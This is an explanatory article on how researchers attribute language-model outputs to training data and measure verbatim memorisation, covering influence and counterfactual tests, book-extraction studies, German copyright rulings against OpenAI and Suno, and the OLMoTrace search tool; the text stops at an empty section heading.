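# Explaining what AI models learn from their training data and how they use it

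## What does it mean to explain what a model learned from its training data?

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. Developers train it on a very large collection of writing, much of it from the web, and afterwards it can state facts, write code and imitate styles found in that collection. Researchers start from the finished model and try to establish what it learned, which documents it learned this from, and how it uses what it learned in a particular answer. Training data attribution is the task of estimating or finding which training examples contributed to a given output. Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, still describe it as a fundamental open problem.

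### How a language model works and how developers train it

Before a model processes text, a separate program splits it into tokens, which are short strings such as a common word, part of a rare word or a punctuation mark. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes a score, called a logit, for every token that could come next. A standard formula turns the logits into probabilities. If token *i* has logit *z*ᵢ, its probability is exp(*z*ᵢ) divided by the sum of exp(*z*ⱼ) over all tokens *j*. The system picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the calculation.

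The calculation depends on the model's weights (also called parameters), which are the numbers that training adjusts. Most current language models are transformers, which arrange the weights in a stack of layers. A transformer represents each token and its context as a long list of numbers called the hidden state, which every layer revises in two steps. The attention step gives each earlier position in the text a relevance score and adds information from those positions to the hidden state, weighted by the scores. For example, a pronoun's hidden state can pick up information about the noun it stands for. The feed-forward step works on each position separately. It multiplies the hidden state by a large matrix of weights, applies a simple nonlinear function, multiplies by another matrix and adds the result back to the hidden state. After the top layer, the model computes the logits from the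 hidden state at the last position.

Training starts from random weights. The training program shows the model a passage, compares the predicted probabilities with the tokens that actually follow, and computes a loss, the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the correct token. It then computes the gradient, which gives for each weight the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight rose slightly. Gradient descent moves every weight a little in the opposite direction:

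new *w* = old *w* − *η* × (gradient of the loss with respect to *w*)

where *η*, the learning rate, is a small number. In practice one update averages the gradients from many passages, so the contributions of different documents mix before they reach a weight at all.

Developers train models in stages. Pretraining runs through a large, general collection of data and takes most of the computing time. Fine-tuning continues with smaller and more selective material, such as example conversations or human ratings of answers, and turns the pretrained model into an assistant. It is unsettled how much fine-tuning changes the model. Anwar, Saparov and colleagues (2024) review evidence on both sides in *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models*, a catalogue of open research problems. Lin and colleagues found that fine-tuning alters the probabilities of only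 a very small fraction of tokens, mostly those related to safety disclaimers and conversational style, whereas Clymer and colleagues found cases where it added new capabilities. A fact in a chatbot's answer therefore probably comes from pretraining, but it may come from fine-tuning.

### Why a trained model keeps no record of its sources

A toy case shows what happens to the sources. Imagine a model with a single weight, *w*, which starts at 0, and three documents that the training program processes in turn. The loss on documents A and B is lowest at *w* = 1; the loss on document C is lowest at *w* = 0. Each update moves *w* halfway from its present value to the value that suits the current document. (Gradient descent does exactly this if the loss is half the squared distance and the learning rate is 0.5.)

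| Documents in training | Path of the weight | Final weight |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0 → 0.5 → 0.75 → 0.375 | 0.375 |
| B, C | 0 → 0.5 → 0.25 | 0.25 |
| A, C | 0 → 0.5 → 0.25 | 0.25 |
| C | 0 → 0 | 0 |

The finished model contains only the number 0.375. Many other document collections would have produced the same value, so we cannot tell from the weight which one the model was trained on.

A log of the updates would be of limited help, because a document's effect on the final weight depends on which other documents are in the training data and on their order. The log would record a change of +0.5 for document A, but training without A ends at 0.25, only 0.125 lower than training with it. The difference is this small because B causes a larger change when A is missing, and C then reduces the gap that remains. Removing both A and B lowers the final weight by 0.375, more than the sum of the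 effects of removing each separately.

Real training has the same structure at a much larger scale. In *Training Data Attribution (TDA)*, Cheng, Bae and colleagues (2024) estimate that the frontier models of that year had roughly 100 billion training examples and 100 billion weights. Almost every example slightly changes almost every weight, and each weight contributes to predictions on unrelated subjects. Developers who have kept the training text can measure a document's effect directly by training again without it, but each test requires another full training run at this scale. Cheng and colleagues mention a method, Datamodels, that trains more than 100,000 small networks on different subsets of the data to learn how removing examples changes the result. Nobody can do that with a large language model, so researchers rely mostly on estimates.

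### Three questions about one answer

Suppose someone asks a model for the capital of Australia and it answers "Canberra". An explanation of this answer has to cover three separate things.

One correct answer, such as naming Canberra as Australia's capital, doesn't establish what a model learned. The model might be reproducing a single sentence from an encyclopedia and fail as soon as the wording of the question changes. It might name Canberra under any wording and in several languages. Or it might have only a loose association, and switch to Sydney when the question also mentions the opera house. An investigator can distinguish these cases by varying the prompt and comparing the answers. *Undesirable Memorization in Large Language Models* (Satvaty, Verberne and Turkmen, 2024) separates verbatim memorisation, the exact reproduction of a training string, from factual memorisation, in which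 the model gives the fact in different words. It also notes that memorisation has no universally accepted definition. Here, memorisation means that a model has stored specific training content in a way that lets it reproduce that content. Most measures of memorisation test for exact wording, so a model that reliably names Canberra can still fail them.

*From which sources did it learn this?* The training text for a large model presumably names Canberra as Australia's capital many thousands of times, in encyclopedias, news reports, quizzes and travel pages. *A Survey of Data Attribution* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) defines data attribution as measuring the influence of each training entity on the model's behaviour. Each part of that definition involves a choice. The entity may be a token, a document, a group of documents or a domain such as news. The behaviour may be the loss on one answer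 or the performance on a test set. The influence is a score. Its size is the strength of the effect, and its sign shows whether the entity reinforced the behaviour or worked against it. For the Canberra answer, the score of any one encyclopedia page may be close to zero even though the score of all pages about Australian government together is large.

*How does the model use what it learned?* This question is about the computation a model runs when it responds to a prompt, such as a request for the capital of Australia. An investigator might follow the hidden states from the token "Australia" to the position where the answer begins, change them at some layer, and see whether the logit for "Canberra" falls. If the prompt includes a web page that names the capital, the model may copy the name from there instead of relying on a stored fact. Parametric knowledge is what a model can state from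 its weights alone. *Towards User-Focused Research in Training Data Attribution for Human-Centered Explainable AI* (2024) makes a related distinction between training data attribution and feature attribution. Feature attribution, the mainstream approach in explainable AI, attributes a prediction to parts of the input and disregards the training data.

Progress on one of these questions may not help answer the others. A retraining experiment could prove that the model answers "Canberra" because of a certain set of pages without showing anything about the layers involved. A complete map of the computation could show where the name enters the hidden state, but the weights there would not record the title, author or date of any source.

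### Contributing to an answer and supporting it

The question about sources is also ambiguous. When a chatbot puts a link after a sentence, the link leads to a page that supports the sentence, which may not be a page the model learned from. In *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023) observe that two research communities had been using "attribution" for different things, and they name each one. Corroborative attribution identifies documents that state or support the output, whether or not they caused it. Contributive attribution identifies the training examples that caused the output, meaning that the output would differ without them.

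A document can support a model's answer without having contributed to it. Suppose a country moves its capital, and only one document in the training text, a newspaper report, mentions the move. The official gazette also records it, but the developers never collected the gazette. When the model correctly names the new capital, the gazette corroborates the answer and is the better source for a reader who wants to check it. But the model learned the fact from the newspaper report, which is the only one of the two that could have contributed to the answer.

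A training document can also influence an output without containing the information in it. A page of quiz questions about other countries' capitals may have helped the model to answer such questions with the name of a city, even though the page never mentions the country being asked about. Worledge and colleagues note that attribution methods do flag training documents whose content is unrelated to the output. They regard this as a practical defect for someone tracing, for example, the origin of a false claim, who needs documents that both influenced the output and contain the claim.

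A corroborative test takes a passage of a model's output and a document, and returns 1 if the document supports the passage and 0 if it does not. Support can mean that the document contains the same words, that the passage paraphrases the document, or that the passage follows from it logically. The document may come from anywhere, and the result does not depend on the model, since the same documents would support the same answer from a different model. Citations alone therefore cannot explain a model's behaviour. A contributive test instead accepts only training documents, and compares the actual model with one trained without the document in question.

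Whether a document counts as a cause of an answer depends on what has to change when the document is left out of training. Existing methods usually look at the loss, which measures how probable the original answer would be for the model trained without the document. Worledge and colleagues propose comparing meanings as well. In their example, a model gives the moon's diameter as "3,475 kilometers". If the model trained without a certain document answered "At least 3,000 kilometers", the document would count as contributive, because the original claim no longer follows. If it answered "3,475,000 meters", the document would not count, because only the unit has changed. A method based on the loss could treat the second case as a large effect. Comparing meanings is closer to what most people want to know, but it remains a proposal, and it needs an actual or simulated second model to produce the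 other answer.

Removing one document at a time can also miss a document's influence when another document has the same effect, as the toy weight showed. If the developers had collected both the gazette and the newspaper, the model might well have named the new capital with either one removed. Testing single removals would then find no cause for a fact that the model plainly got from its training text. Deng and colleagues describe methods that address this by scoring groups of documents, or by averaging a document's effect over many different subsets of the data. A machine learning practitioner interviewed for *Exploring Practitioner Perspectives On Training Data Attribution Explanations* (2023) likewise said from experience that attribution to a single training sample is unlikely to be informative.

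Similarity of content can't replace a contributive test either. Cheng and colleagues explain that removing training examples that resemble an output need not change the output much. They cite an image comparison in which a similarity method found pictures that looked more like the query than those a retraining method found, but predicted the effects of removal less accurately. They report similar observations for the language model mT5 on a fact-tracing test.

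### Where the research agenda comes from

Work on these questions predates large language models. In 2017, Koh and Liang brought influence functions into deep learning. These are formulas that estimate the effect of giving one training example slightly more or less weight. The research agenda for language models took shape mainly between 2023 and 2025. Anwar and colleagues list 18 challenges for making such models safe, with more than 200 research questions. One is how to scale up training data attribution, influence functions in particular, and use the results to improve pretraining data. They noted that most methods did not scale and often missed relevant training samples. The methods were also based on different ideals, and even those with the same ideal approximated it differently. They considered it unclear how to treat a model trained in several stages with different loss functions,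 as every chatbot is, and knew of no theoretically grounded method for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards.

A related question in the same catalogue is how to change pretraining so that the resulting models are easier to interpret. Anwar and colleagues mention several routes: models whose structure developers can translate into readable code, training that makes a model's internal causal structure match one the developers chose in advance, and architectures that make neurons less likely to respond to several unrelated things. This work aims to produce models that can be explained, rather than to explain the models that ordinary training produces.

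In her doctoral dissertation at the University of Washington, *Rethinking Data Use in Large Language Models*, Sewon Min (2024) set out a research programme on how models use the very large text collections they are trained on. In *Navigating the Ocean of Language Model Training Data*, Jiacheng Liu (2025), at the same university, called understanding the training data a crucial step toward understanding the models.

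*Large Language Model Sourcing* (Pang, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a survey, distinguishes tracing an output to the model that wrote it, to components inside the model, to its training data, and to external data such as retrieved documents. It divides the methods for all four into two kinds. Some infer a source after the fact from outputs, activations or gradients, while others check for identifiers planted in the data or the model beforehand. Inference after the fact works on models as they are but yields estimates. Planted identifiers could make the source verifiable, but only if someone adds them before training and they survive it.

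### Who wants the answers

Developers have the most immediate use for attribution. When a model makes a false or toxic statement, they want to find the training text behind it and filter or replace that text. In a report commissioned by the Future of Life Foundation, Cheng and colleagues expect such benefits to be enough to persuade AI companies to invest. Ordinary practitioners have shown less interest. *Exploring Practitioner Perspectives* found through interviews that model developers were generally unaware of training data attribution and did not use it even where it would have suited their problem. They also had trouble with missing data and wrong formats, which evaluations of attribution methods seldom consider.

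*Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) argues that attribution should be judged by its usefulness in pretraining decisions, and that its distinctive contribution to them is explanation. The examples that most influenced a model in the past need not be the ones it should see next, but developers can learn why those examples mattered. By that standard, a ranking of influential documents is incomplete without an explanation of their influence.

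Rights holders want to know whether a model used their work, and some hope for royalties. This is a contributive question with unusually strict requirements. Worledge and colleagues point out that a scheme for crediting authors has to find all the contributing documents, whereas a fact-checker may need only one good source. They add that the scheme has to give the same result each time it runs, or the payments will not be fair. In their view, lawyers who draft documents with a language model need both kinds of attribution. Supporting sources confirm that a document follows local law, which may not be in the training data, and training sources show where its concepts came from.

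Scientists mainly want to understand how models generalise. A model that solves a problem may have worked out a method or may have seen the solution in training, and Satvaty and colleagues remark that the two can look the same from the outside. One way to tell them apart is to find out which relevant texts were in the training data and whether the answer depended on them.

Auditors would use attribution to examine training data that they cannot simply read through, but companies keep their training data private to protect a competitive advantage, limit their legal exposure and honour privacy or licensing terms. Cheng and colleagues thought it highly unlikely that governments would force companies to open attribution tools to the public, and expected most companies to prefer using such tools internally. Outside researchers who want to check an attribution against the real training text therefore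 need a model whose text is available. Berdoz and colleagues, for instance, tested their method on pretrained models with known datasets.

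## How much training text do models memorise, and how is it measured?

A model that names Canberra as Australia's capital could have learned this from any of thousands of pages. But if it continues a page of a novel word for word, its developers almost certainly trained it on that novel or on something that quotes it. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) distinguishes memorisation, in which the model's weights store the text, from extraction, in which the model outputs it. Researchers mostly measure memorisation through extraction, so careful counts tend to be too low because some memorised text never comes out.

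### Four measures

The standard test is verbatim continuation. A researcher takes a passage from the training text, usually 100 tokens long, and gives the model the first half (the prefix). The model then adds the most probable token at each step (greedy decoding). The passage counts as memorised only if the model's next 50 tokens exactly match the second half (the suffix), so one wrong token is enough to fail the test. Duan, Khona and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Latent Memories in Large Language Models*, consider this too strict. They count how many tokens one would have to insert, delete or replace to turn the model's continuation into the real one.

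Because deployed systems usually sample their tokens, the same prompt can lead to different continuations. Probabilistic extraction, a measure that Hayes and colleagues introduced, is the probability that sampling yields the exact suffix. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, compute it by multiplying the probabilities of the suffix tokens:

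*p* = P(token 1 | prefix) × P(token 2 | prefix, token 1) × … × P(token 50 | prefix, tokens 1 to 49)

If each of the 50 tokens has a probability of 90%, *p* is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%, and the exact suffix would appear about once in 200 attempts. At 50% per token, *p* would be about one in a quadrillion. Cooper and colleagues count a passage as extracted if *p* is at least 0.1%, which requires an average of about 87% per token. A single run of the model over the passage gives all 50 probabilities, so researchers can calculate *p* without sampling repeatedly.

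Neither test shows whether the model would have produced the passage anyway. Counterfactual memorisation compares models trained with a passage *x* and models trained without it:

memorisation of *x* = (average score on *x* of models trained with it) − (average score on *x* of models trained without it)

The score might be the share of tokens in *x* that a model predicts correctly. If this is 95% when the model is trained with *x* and 30% when it is trained without it, the memorisation of *x* is the difference, 0.65. This is a contributive test in which the output is the training passage itself, so it too requires retraining.

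Capacity, the last of the four, describes the whole model instead of one passage. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on random data, which has no patterns to generalise from, so a model can predict it only by storing it. Without a model, writing down a random string of 100 zeros and ones takes 100 bits. If a model gives each correct digit a probability of 90%, an efficient code needs only −log₂ 0.9 ≈ 0.15 bits per digit, or about 15 bits for the string, so the model holds about 85 bits of information about it. As the dataset grows, the total information held about all the strings rises and then levels off. Morris and colleagues put this ceiling at about 3.6 bits per parameter for GPT-family models.

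Other set-ups give much lower figures. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.78 bits per parameter for very small transformers, and presents its maxima as amounts the models achieved, not as limits of the architecture. In *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026) find 0.5 to 1 bit per parameter using a cruder method, which counts the full 100 bits for every 100-bit sequence that a model predicts with 90% accuracy. In all three studies, capacity grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters. Even at the highest estimate, 3.6 bits per parameter, models have far too little capacity to store all their training text. Pythia-1B, an open research model with about a billion parameters, was trained on 300 billion tokens, so at that rate it could hold about 0.012 bits per token.

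The tests for single passages can disagree. The cases below are invented, and each has a suffix of 50 tokens.

| Passage | Greedy continuation | Sampling, threshold 0.1% | Comparison with models trained without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every token is the top choice, with a probability of 60% | Memorised | Not memorised (*p* is about 8 in a trillion) | Depends on those models |
| 49 tokens have 99%; one has 40% and a wrong token has 55% | Not memorised | Memorised (*p* is about 24%) | Depends on those models |
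| An alphabetical list with 99% per token | Memorised | Memorised (*p* is about 61%) | Hardly memorised, because other lists teach the same pattern |
| A private letter; training raises *p* from 10⁻⁸⁰ to 10⁻⁴⁰, but many tokens are still not the top choice | Not memorised | Not memorised | Memorised, if the score is based on probability |

### What models have memorised from books

Models memorise some texts far more than others, which averages over random passages don't show. Books3 is a collection of nearly 200,000 books that circulated through file sharing, and Meta used it to train its Llama models. Llama 3.1 70B, which has 70 billion parameters, memorised only about 0.6% of random sequences from Books3, but Cooper and colleagues found that the model had memorised practically all of George Orwell's *1984*.

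They tested 14 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, on 200 books from Books3. They drew half of the books at random and chose the other half, which included popular titles, obscure ones and works by authors who were suing Meta. In each book they moved a window of 100 tokens forward ten characters at a time and computed *p* for the second half of each window, the suffix. *The Great Gatsby* gives about 27,000 windows. A book's coverage is the share of its characters that lie in at least one suffix with *p* above a chosen threshold.

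| Model | Book | Coverage at *p* ≥ 1% | at *p* ≥ 10% | at *p* ≥ 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 90.9% | 75.4% | 43.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 25.5% | 15.0% | 4.4% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
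| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

Most of the 200 books show little memorisation, as with *Sandman Slim*, a novel by one of the plaintiffs. Even at the lowest threshold, 0.1%, the two large Llama models in the table cover less than 2% of most books, though they cover more than 10% of many others. Coverage also varies between models of similar size. For *The Alchemist*, it is about 49% for Llama 3.1 70B, 6% for Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B and 4% for DeepSeek's 67-billion-parameter model. In the most extreme result, Llama 3.1 70B wrote out nearly all of *Harry Potter* when given only the book's first few words. The similarity score was 0.992, where 1 is a perfect match. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) found that commercial models could also reproduce long parts of some copyrighted books, although most of their experiments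 yielded far less.

Each suffix needs its own prompt from the book, so a user must already have the text to extract it this way, and 91% coverage doesn't mean that the model would produce 91% of the book in one piece. Low coverage can also understate how much is stored. For Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, the coverage for Llama 3.1 70B rises from 12.5% to nearly 80% if the prefixes have 800 tokens instead of 50. The sample is only a thousandth of Books3, and half of it was hand-picked, so it can't be used to estimate what share of all books these models have memorised. Finally, Cooper and colleagues used versions of the models that simply continue a text, and chatbots often behave differently.

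### Why models memorise some passages and not others

Repetition is the best-established cause of memorisation. Duan and colleagues found that memorisation in Pythia-1B and in Amber-7B, another open model, rises with the logarithm of the number of repetitions. Going from one copy to ten adds about as much memorisation as going from ten to a hundred. Famous quotations show the same effect. Cooper and colleagues found that the seven largest models they tested, which came from several companies, had all memorised the same two parts of *Beloved*, both of which contain lines that many websites quote.

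In *FictionalQA*, Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025) tested how repetition affects memorisation. They generated news articles, blog posts and other documents about invented events, so that the content could not have been in any model's earlier training data. They then fine-tuned Llama and Gemma models on a mixture of 5% invented documents and 95% ordinary web text. At first the models almost never completed the last 50 tokens of an invented document correctly. After several passes over the documents they often did, but their success rate on similar documents left out of training stayed near zero.

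Larger models generally memorise more, though not always more of a given book. At the 50% threshold, Pythia 12B has memorised slightly more of *Sandman Slim* than Llama 3.1 70B has.

The third cause is the text's predictability. Duan and colleagues measured this with an ordinary compression program, dividing a passage's compressed length by its original length. Passages that compress well, such as lists and repeated phrases, need fewer repetitions before a model can reproduce them. The model has to store little about such a passage because it can predict most of the text from general patterns. So the passages that models reproduce most easily are often weak evidence that they remember a particular document.

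Word-for-word memorisation is also a poor measure of which facts a model has learned. When the invented documents made up half or all of the training data, Kirchenbauer and colleagues' models memorised the wording and showed no sign of generalising. At 5%, the models got better at answering questions about the invented events. Varied documents helped more than bare lists of the same facts. However, Kirchenbauer and colleagues warn that the models may have learned the general character of the invented material rather than the individual facts.

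### How memorised text forms, fades and returns

Models begin to memorise very early in training. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) tracks 128 passages per model through the training of Pythia models, whose developers published many intermediate versions. Half of the passages are memorised, meaning that the finished model continues them correctly for 32 tokens, and the other half are controls. In Pythia-1B, the loss on memorised passages with more than five copies in the training data separated from the loss on the controls after 256 steps. For memorised passages with at most five copies, this took about 1,000 steps, less than 1% of training. By step 10,000, the model's top choice was correct for more than 80% of the tokens in the memorised passages.

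Eichin and colleagues then asked why rare passages last without repetition. They split the change in a passage's loss at each step into parts, one for each training example in the batch. For a passage *x* and one example, the part is

change in loss on *x* = −(sensitivity of *x*) × (size of the update) × cos *θ*

The sensitivity is how strongly the loss on *x* reacts to a change in the weights. *θ* is the angle between the direction the example moves the weights and the direction that lowers the loss on *x* fastest. The example strengthens the memory of *x* if the cosine of *θ* is positive and weakens it if the cosine is negative.

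When the example was the passage itself, the average cosine was 0.3 to 0.4 for memorised passages with many copies, about 0.25 for rare memorised passages and about 0.18 for controls, so memorised passages gained more from each exposure. But for passages with many copies, the cosine with the rest of the training data was negative, so other text kept overwriting them and only new copies restored them. For rare memorised passages it was close to zero, so they needed little restoring. Eichin and colleagues simulated the updates behind these numbers because Pythia's developers did not publish the optimiser's internal state, and the simulation left out one term of the real update rule.

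Duan and colleagues had already found that rare text can persist. They selected passages that Pythia-1B saw only once, early in training, and that are hard to compress. The number of errors in the model's 64-token continuations went up and down between checkpoints, with no overall trend. For some passages, the continuation had more than 50 errors at step 10,000 and fewer than 10 at some point in the next 10,000 steps, although the model had not seen the passage again. Duan and colleagues call this latent memorisation.

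To check that the text was still in the weights, they took the version from step 10,000, added a little random noise to every weight, and repeated this 200 times for each passage. For many latent passages, at least one of the 200 altered models reproduced the text. The procedure failed for passages the model had never memorised or had not yet seen, so luck is an unlikely explanation. Sampling 200 continuations from the unaltered model didn't recover the latent passages either. A failed extraction test therefore does not prove that a text has left the weights.

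The model may have seen these passages more than once. Duan and colleagues removed passages that shared a run of 30 or more tokens with other training text, but the examples they print include an automatic reply from a chat channel and a blog's legal disclaimer, and near-copies of such texts are common on the web.

Nguyen and colleagues observed far more forgetting in an artificial setting. They trained small transformers on 100,000 random sequences of zeros and ones, then replaced all the sequences with new ones after 40,000 iterations. By the end of training, the models had forgotten the old set. But they learned the new set faster than the first, and the largest one-layer model memorised some sequences after training on them once. Practice evidently made the models better at memorising, even though the sequences were unrelated. Ordinary training data doesn't change this abruptly, which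 may explain why Duan and colleagues saw so much less forgetting.

The two studies from 2026 disagree about whether larger models memorise faster. Nguyen and colleagues found that larger models need fewer presentations of a random sequence to memorise it. Eichin and colleagues followed a small sample of natural text, and their results contradict an earlier finding that larger models memorise faster. Both studies could be right about the kind of text they used. Eichin and colleagues do confirm that larger models forget less.

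They also report a problem that affects much of this work. They could not reproduce the 32-token continuation for 10% to 20% of their memorised passages, which came from an existing list for the same Pythia models. They suspect small numerical differences between computers. When two tokens are almost equally probable, such a difference can change which one ranks first, and therefore whether the whole passage counts as memorised.

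### Can a model complete text it never saw?

The main objection to all extraction tests is that a model may produce a passage it was not trained on. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) lists sequences that a model still completed after a strict filter removed overlapping text from its training data. They include a calendar that continues from "Sunday, December 21", the alphabet, the chapter list "Part 1, Part 2", and the standard wording of an online dictionary entry, filled in with the name of a mushroom. They also include George Washington's successors and their terms of office, which a model can learn from many differently worded pages.

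*Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeats the experiment with OLMo-2-1B, a model with public training data. The experimenters found many sequences that an intermediate version of the model had memorised, with software licences and other boilerplate especially common. They picked 1,000 sequences, deleted every exact occurrence from the training data, and trained again to see which ones the new model could still complete. This is close to a counterfactual test, but it removes only exact copies. The same licence with a different year or company name can remain in the data, and the model can learn nearly the same text from it.

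The usual reply is that ordinary prose is much less predictable than a calendar. Cooper and colleagues ran their test on four books published in 2025, after Meta finished collecting data for Llama 3.1. In the novel *Great Big Beautiful Life*, apart from the copyright notice and popular quotations, no suffix reached a probability of 10⁻¹³ per cent, a trillionth of their threshold. If a model reproduces 50 tokens of distinctive prose, the passage was almost certainly in its training data.

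Reproduction can show that a text was in the training data, but if the text appears in several documents, it can't show which one the model learned it from. Cooper and colleagues also tested Phi 4, which Microsoft did not train on whole copyrighted books, on Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*. Phi 4 completed a few passages, including lines the book quotes from the King James Bible and a 2004 speech by Barack Obama. It had presumably learned them from other sources that quote them.

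Short matches between a model's output and a book are weak evidence of memorisation. In a 2026 note, Cooper criticises a paper called *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, which claims that some commercial models can reproduce up to 85–90% of certain books. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* counts any run of five or more words that an output shares with the book, and pools the matches from thousands of outputs. The field's usual minimum is 50 tokens, or about 37 words. Cooper points out that a phrase such as "two cups on the table" could occur in any novel. The prompts also contained detailed summaries of the passages, so a model could match the book by rearranging names and events from the prompt. For 24 of the 243 combinations of book and model, the paper reports that the pooled matches cover between 20% and 51% of the book, although no single output matched its passage for more than 20 words in a row.

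Cooper helped to develop the rival coverage measure, so he is not neutral, but he accepts the paper's longest matches, which run to hundreds of words, as genuine extraction. His main demand, which anyone can check, is for the same measurement on books the models could not have seen, to find out how high the score goes without memorisation. The paper reports no such control.

### Do the weights contain copies?

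This research has a practical use in copyright law, because a model that contains a copy of a song or book may itself infringe the author's rights. On 11 November 2025 the Regional Court of Munich decided a case that GEMA, the German collecting society for music authors, brought against OpenAI over the lyrics of nine songs. OpenAI argued that its models store only statistical patterns, not specific texts, and that users are responsible for what their prompts produce. According to Mondaq's *The Historic Ruling Of The Regional Court In Munich*, both sides agreed that OpenAI had trained on the lyrics. The court noted that ChatGPT reproduced large parts of the lyrics in response to simple requests, and that the lyrics were too long and complex for this to be a coincidence. It held that storing a text as numerical probability values still counts as reproducing it. GEMA did not have to show where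 in the model the lyrics are.

European law allows copying for text and data mining, but the court did not accept this as a defence. Mondaq's *AI Training Meets Copyright Law* explains that the judges read the exception as covering temporary analysis, not a lasting copy inside a model. They also held OpenAI, not its users, responsible for the outputs. OpenAI has appealed to the Higher Regional Court in Munich. Deutschlandfunk's *ChatGPT-Firma geht gegen Urteil zu Nutzung von Liedtexten* (2026) reports OpenAI's view that the ruling misunderstands how the models work, since they keep no copies that anyone could simply retrieve.

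The Munich court took the same position again in 2026, when it ruled for GEMA against Suno, whose system generates music. Suno is considering an appeal, according to Music Week's *GEMA wins court ruling on breach of copyright*. The judges compared the model to a JPEG or MP3 file, which also discards some detail and still counts as a copy. The Freelance's *German court finds 'AI' outfit liable for copyright* (2026) describes this as a direct contradiction of the November 2025 British ruling in Getty Images v Stability AI, which concerned an image generator. Part of Getty's claim had failed on a separate question, whether a British court could rule on training that took place abroad.

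American courts have mostly considered training and outputs. Ahmed and colleagues note that the two US judgments available when they wrote found that training can be fair use, within limits. They add that the plaintiffs in both cases had failed to show substantial extraction of their own works. Cooper and colleagues think that Llama 3.1 70B may legally be a derivative work of the first *Harry Potter* book, because it contains so much of the book's protected text. Fair use might still protect the model, but less easily if a company distributes the weights than if it keeps them private. If a court found infringement, it could award damages of up to $150,000 per work or order the destruction of the model. Cooper and colleagues doubt, however, that authors can bring such claims as a class. The weights may contain almost all of one plaintiff's novel and almost none of another's, so a court would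 have to examine the evidence for each book and each model.

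## Can an output be traced to a training document by searching for matching text?

A developer who wants to remove the source of a false claim has to find the web page it came from. This wasn't necessary in the Munich case, where it was enough that OpenAI had trained on the lyrics. The most direct way to look for the page is to search the training text for the words of the model's answer. This requires the complete training text, but no retraining or access to the weights.

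### How OLMoTrace searches trillions of tokens

The Allen Institute for AI publishes the weights and training text of its OLMo models. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that searches this text for pieces of a model's answer. For OLMo-2-32B-Instruct, the search covers 3.2 billion documents with 4.6 trillion tokens, from pretraining through fine-tuning. The user sees the answer with the matching pieces highlighted, next to the documents that contain them.

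Reading the whole corpus for every answer would take far too long, so the tool uses an index called a suffix array. A suffix is all the text from a given position onwards. The index lists the suffixes in sorted order, as a dictionary lists words, so suffixes that start with the same phrase are next to each other. To find a phrase, the program goes to the middle of the list, discards the half that cannot contain the phrase, and repeats, which takes about 40 steps for a corpus of this size.

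Here is the index for a corpus of two invented documents. Document A is "Canberra is the capital of Australia" and document B is "Sydney is the largest city". Each word counts as one token.

| Entry | Suffix | Document |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Australia | A |
| 2 | Canberra is the capital of Australia | A |
| 3 | capital of Australia | A |
| 4 | city | B |
| 5 | is the capital of Australia | A |
| 6 | is the largest city | B |
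| 7 | largest city | B |
| 8 | of Australia | A |
| 9 | Sydney is the largest city | B |
| 10 | the capital of Australia | A |
| 11 | the largest city | B |

Suppose the model answers "Sydney is the capital of Australia". The tool looks up the answer starting from its first word, then from its second, and so on. The full answer is not in the list, but it would sort between entries 8 and 9. The longest match must be with one of these neighbours, and entry 9 shares the words "Sydney is the". The lookup from the second word matches entry 5 through to the end of the answer. Later lookups only find shorter pieces of that match, so the tool drops them. This leaves two spans, "Sydney is the" and "is the capital of Australia". The real tool also excludes spans that continue past a full stop or a line break, or that start or end in the middle of a word.

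Most such spans are uninteresting, so the tool keeps only one for every 20 tokens of the answer, rounded up. It chooses the spans with the lowest product of token frequencies, which favours long spans and rare words. In the example, "is" and "the" each make up 2/11 of the corpus and every other word 1/11:

"Sydney is the": 1/11 × 2/11 × 2/11 ≈ 0.3%

"is the capital of Australia": 2/11 × 2/11 × 1/11 × 1/11 × 1/11 ≈ 0.0025%

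The answer has six tokens, so the tool keeps only the second span. For each remaining span, it retrieves up to ten passages that contain the span, choosing at random if there are more. It then merges overlapping spans, and merges passages from the same document. It ranks the documents with BM25, a standard search formula that scores a document higher for each word it shares with the query, especially rare words, and corrects for the document's length. The query is the user's question together with the model's answer.

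In the example, only document A is left, so the tool would highlight five of the six words in a false answer and show a document that contradicts it. A user who opens the document will notice the error, but one who looks only at the highlighting could mistake it for confirmation.

Liu and colleagues timed the search on 98 conversations with an average answer length of 458 tokens. Finding the spans and retrieving the documents took 4.46 seconds on average, on a machine without graphics processors. They also had the documents rated for relevance, from 0 (a different topic) to 3 (a direct match). A human expert rated the results of an early version of the system, and GPT-4o, whose ratings mostly agreed with the expert's, rated those of later versions. In the final version, the first document scored 1.82 on average and the top five scored 1.50. About 63% of the first documents scored at least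 2, meaning they were on the right topic. The researchers apparently used the same conversations to adjust the settings, so the scores may be slightly too high. The scale measures only relevance to the conversation, not influence on the model.

### When the wording differs

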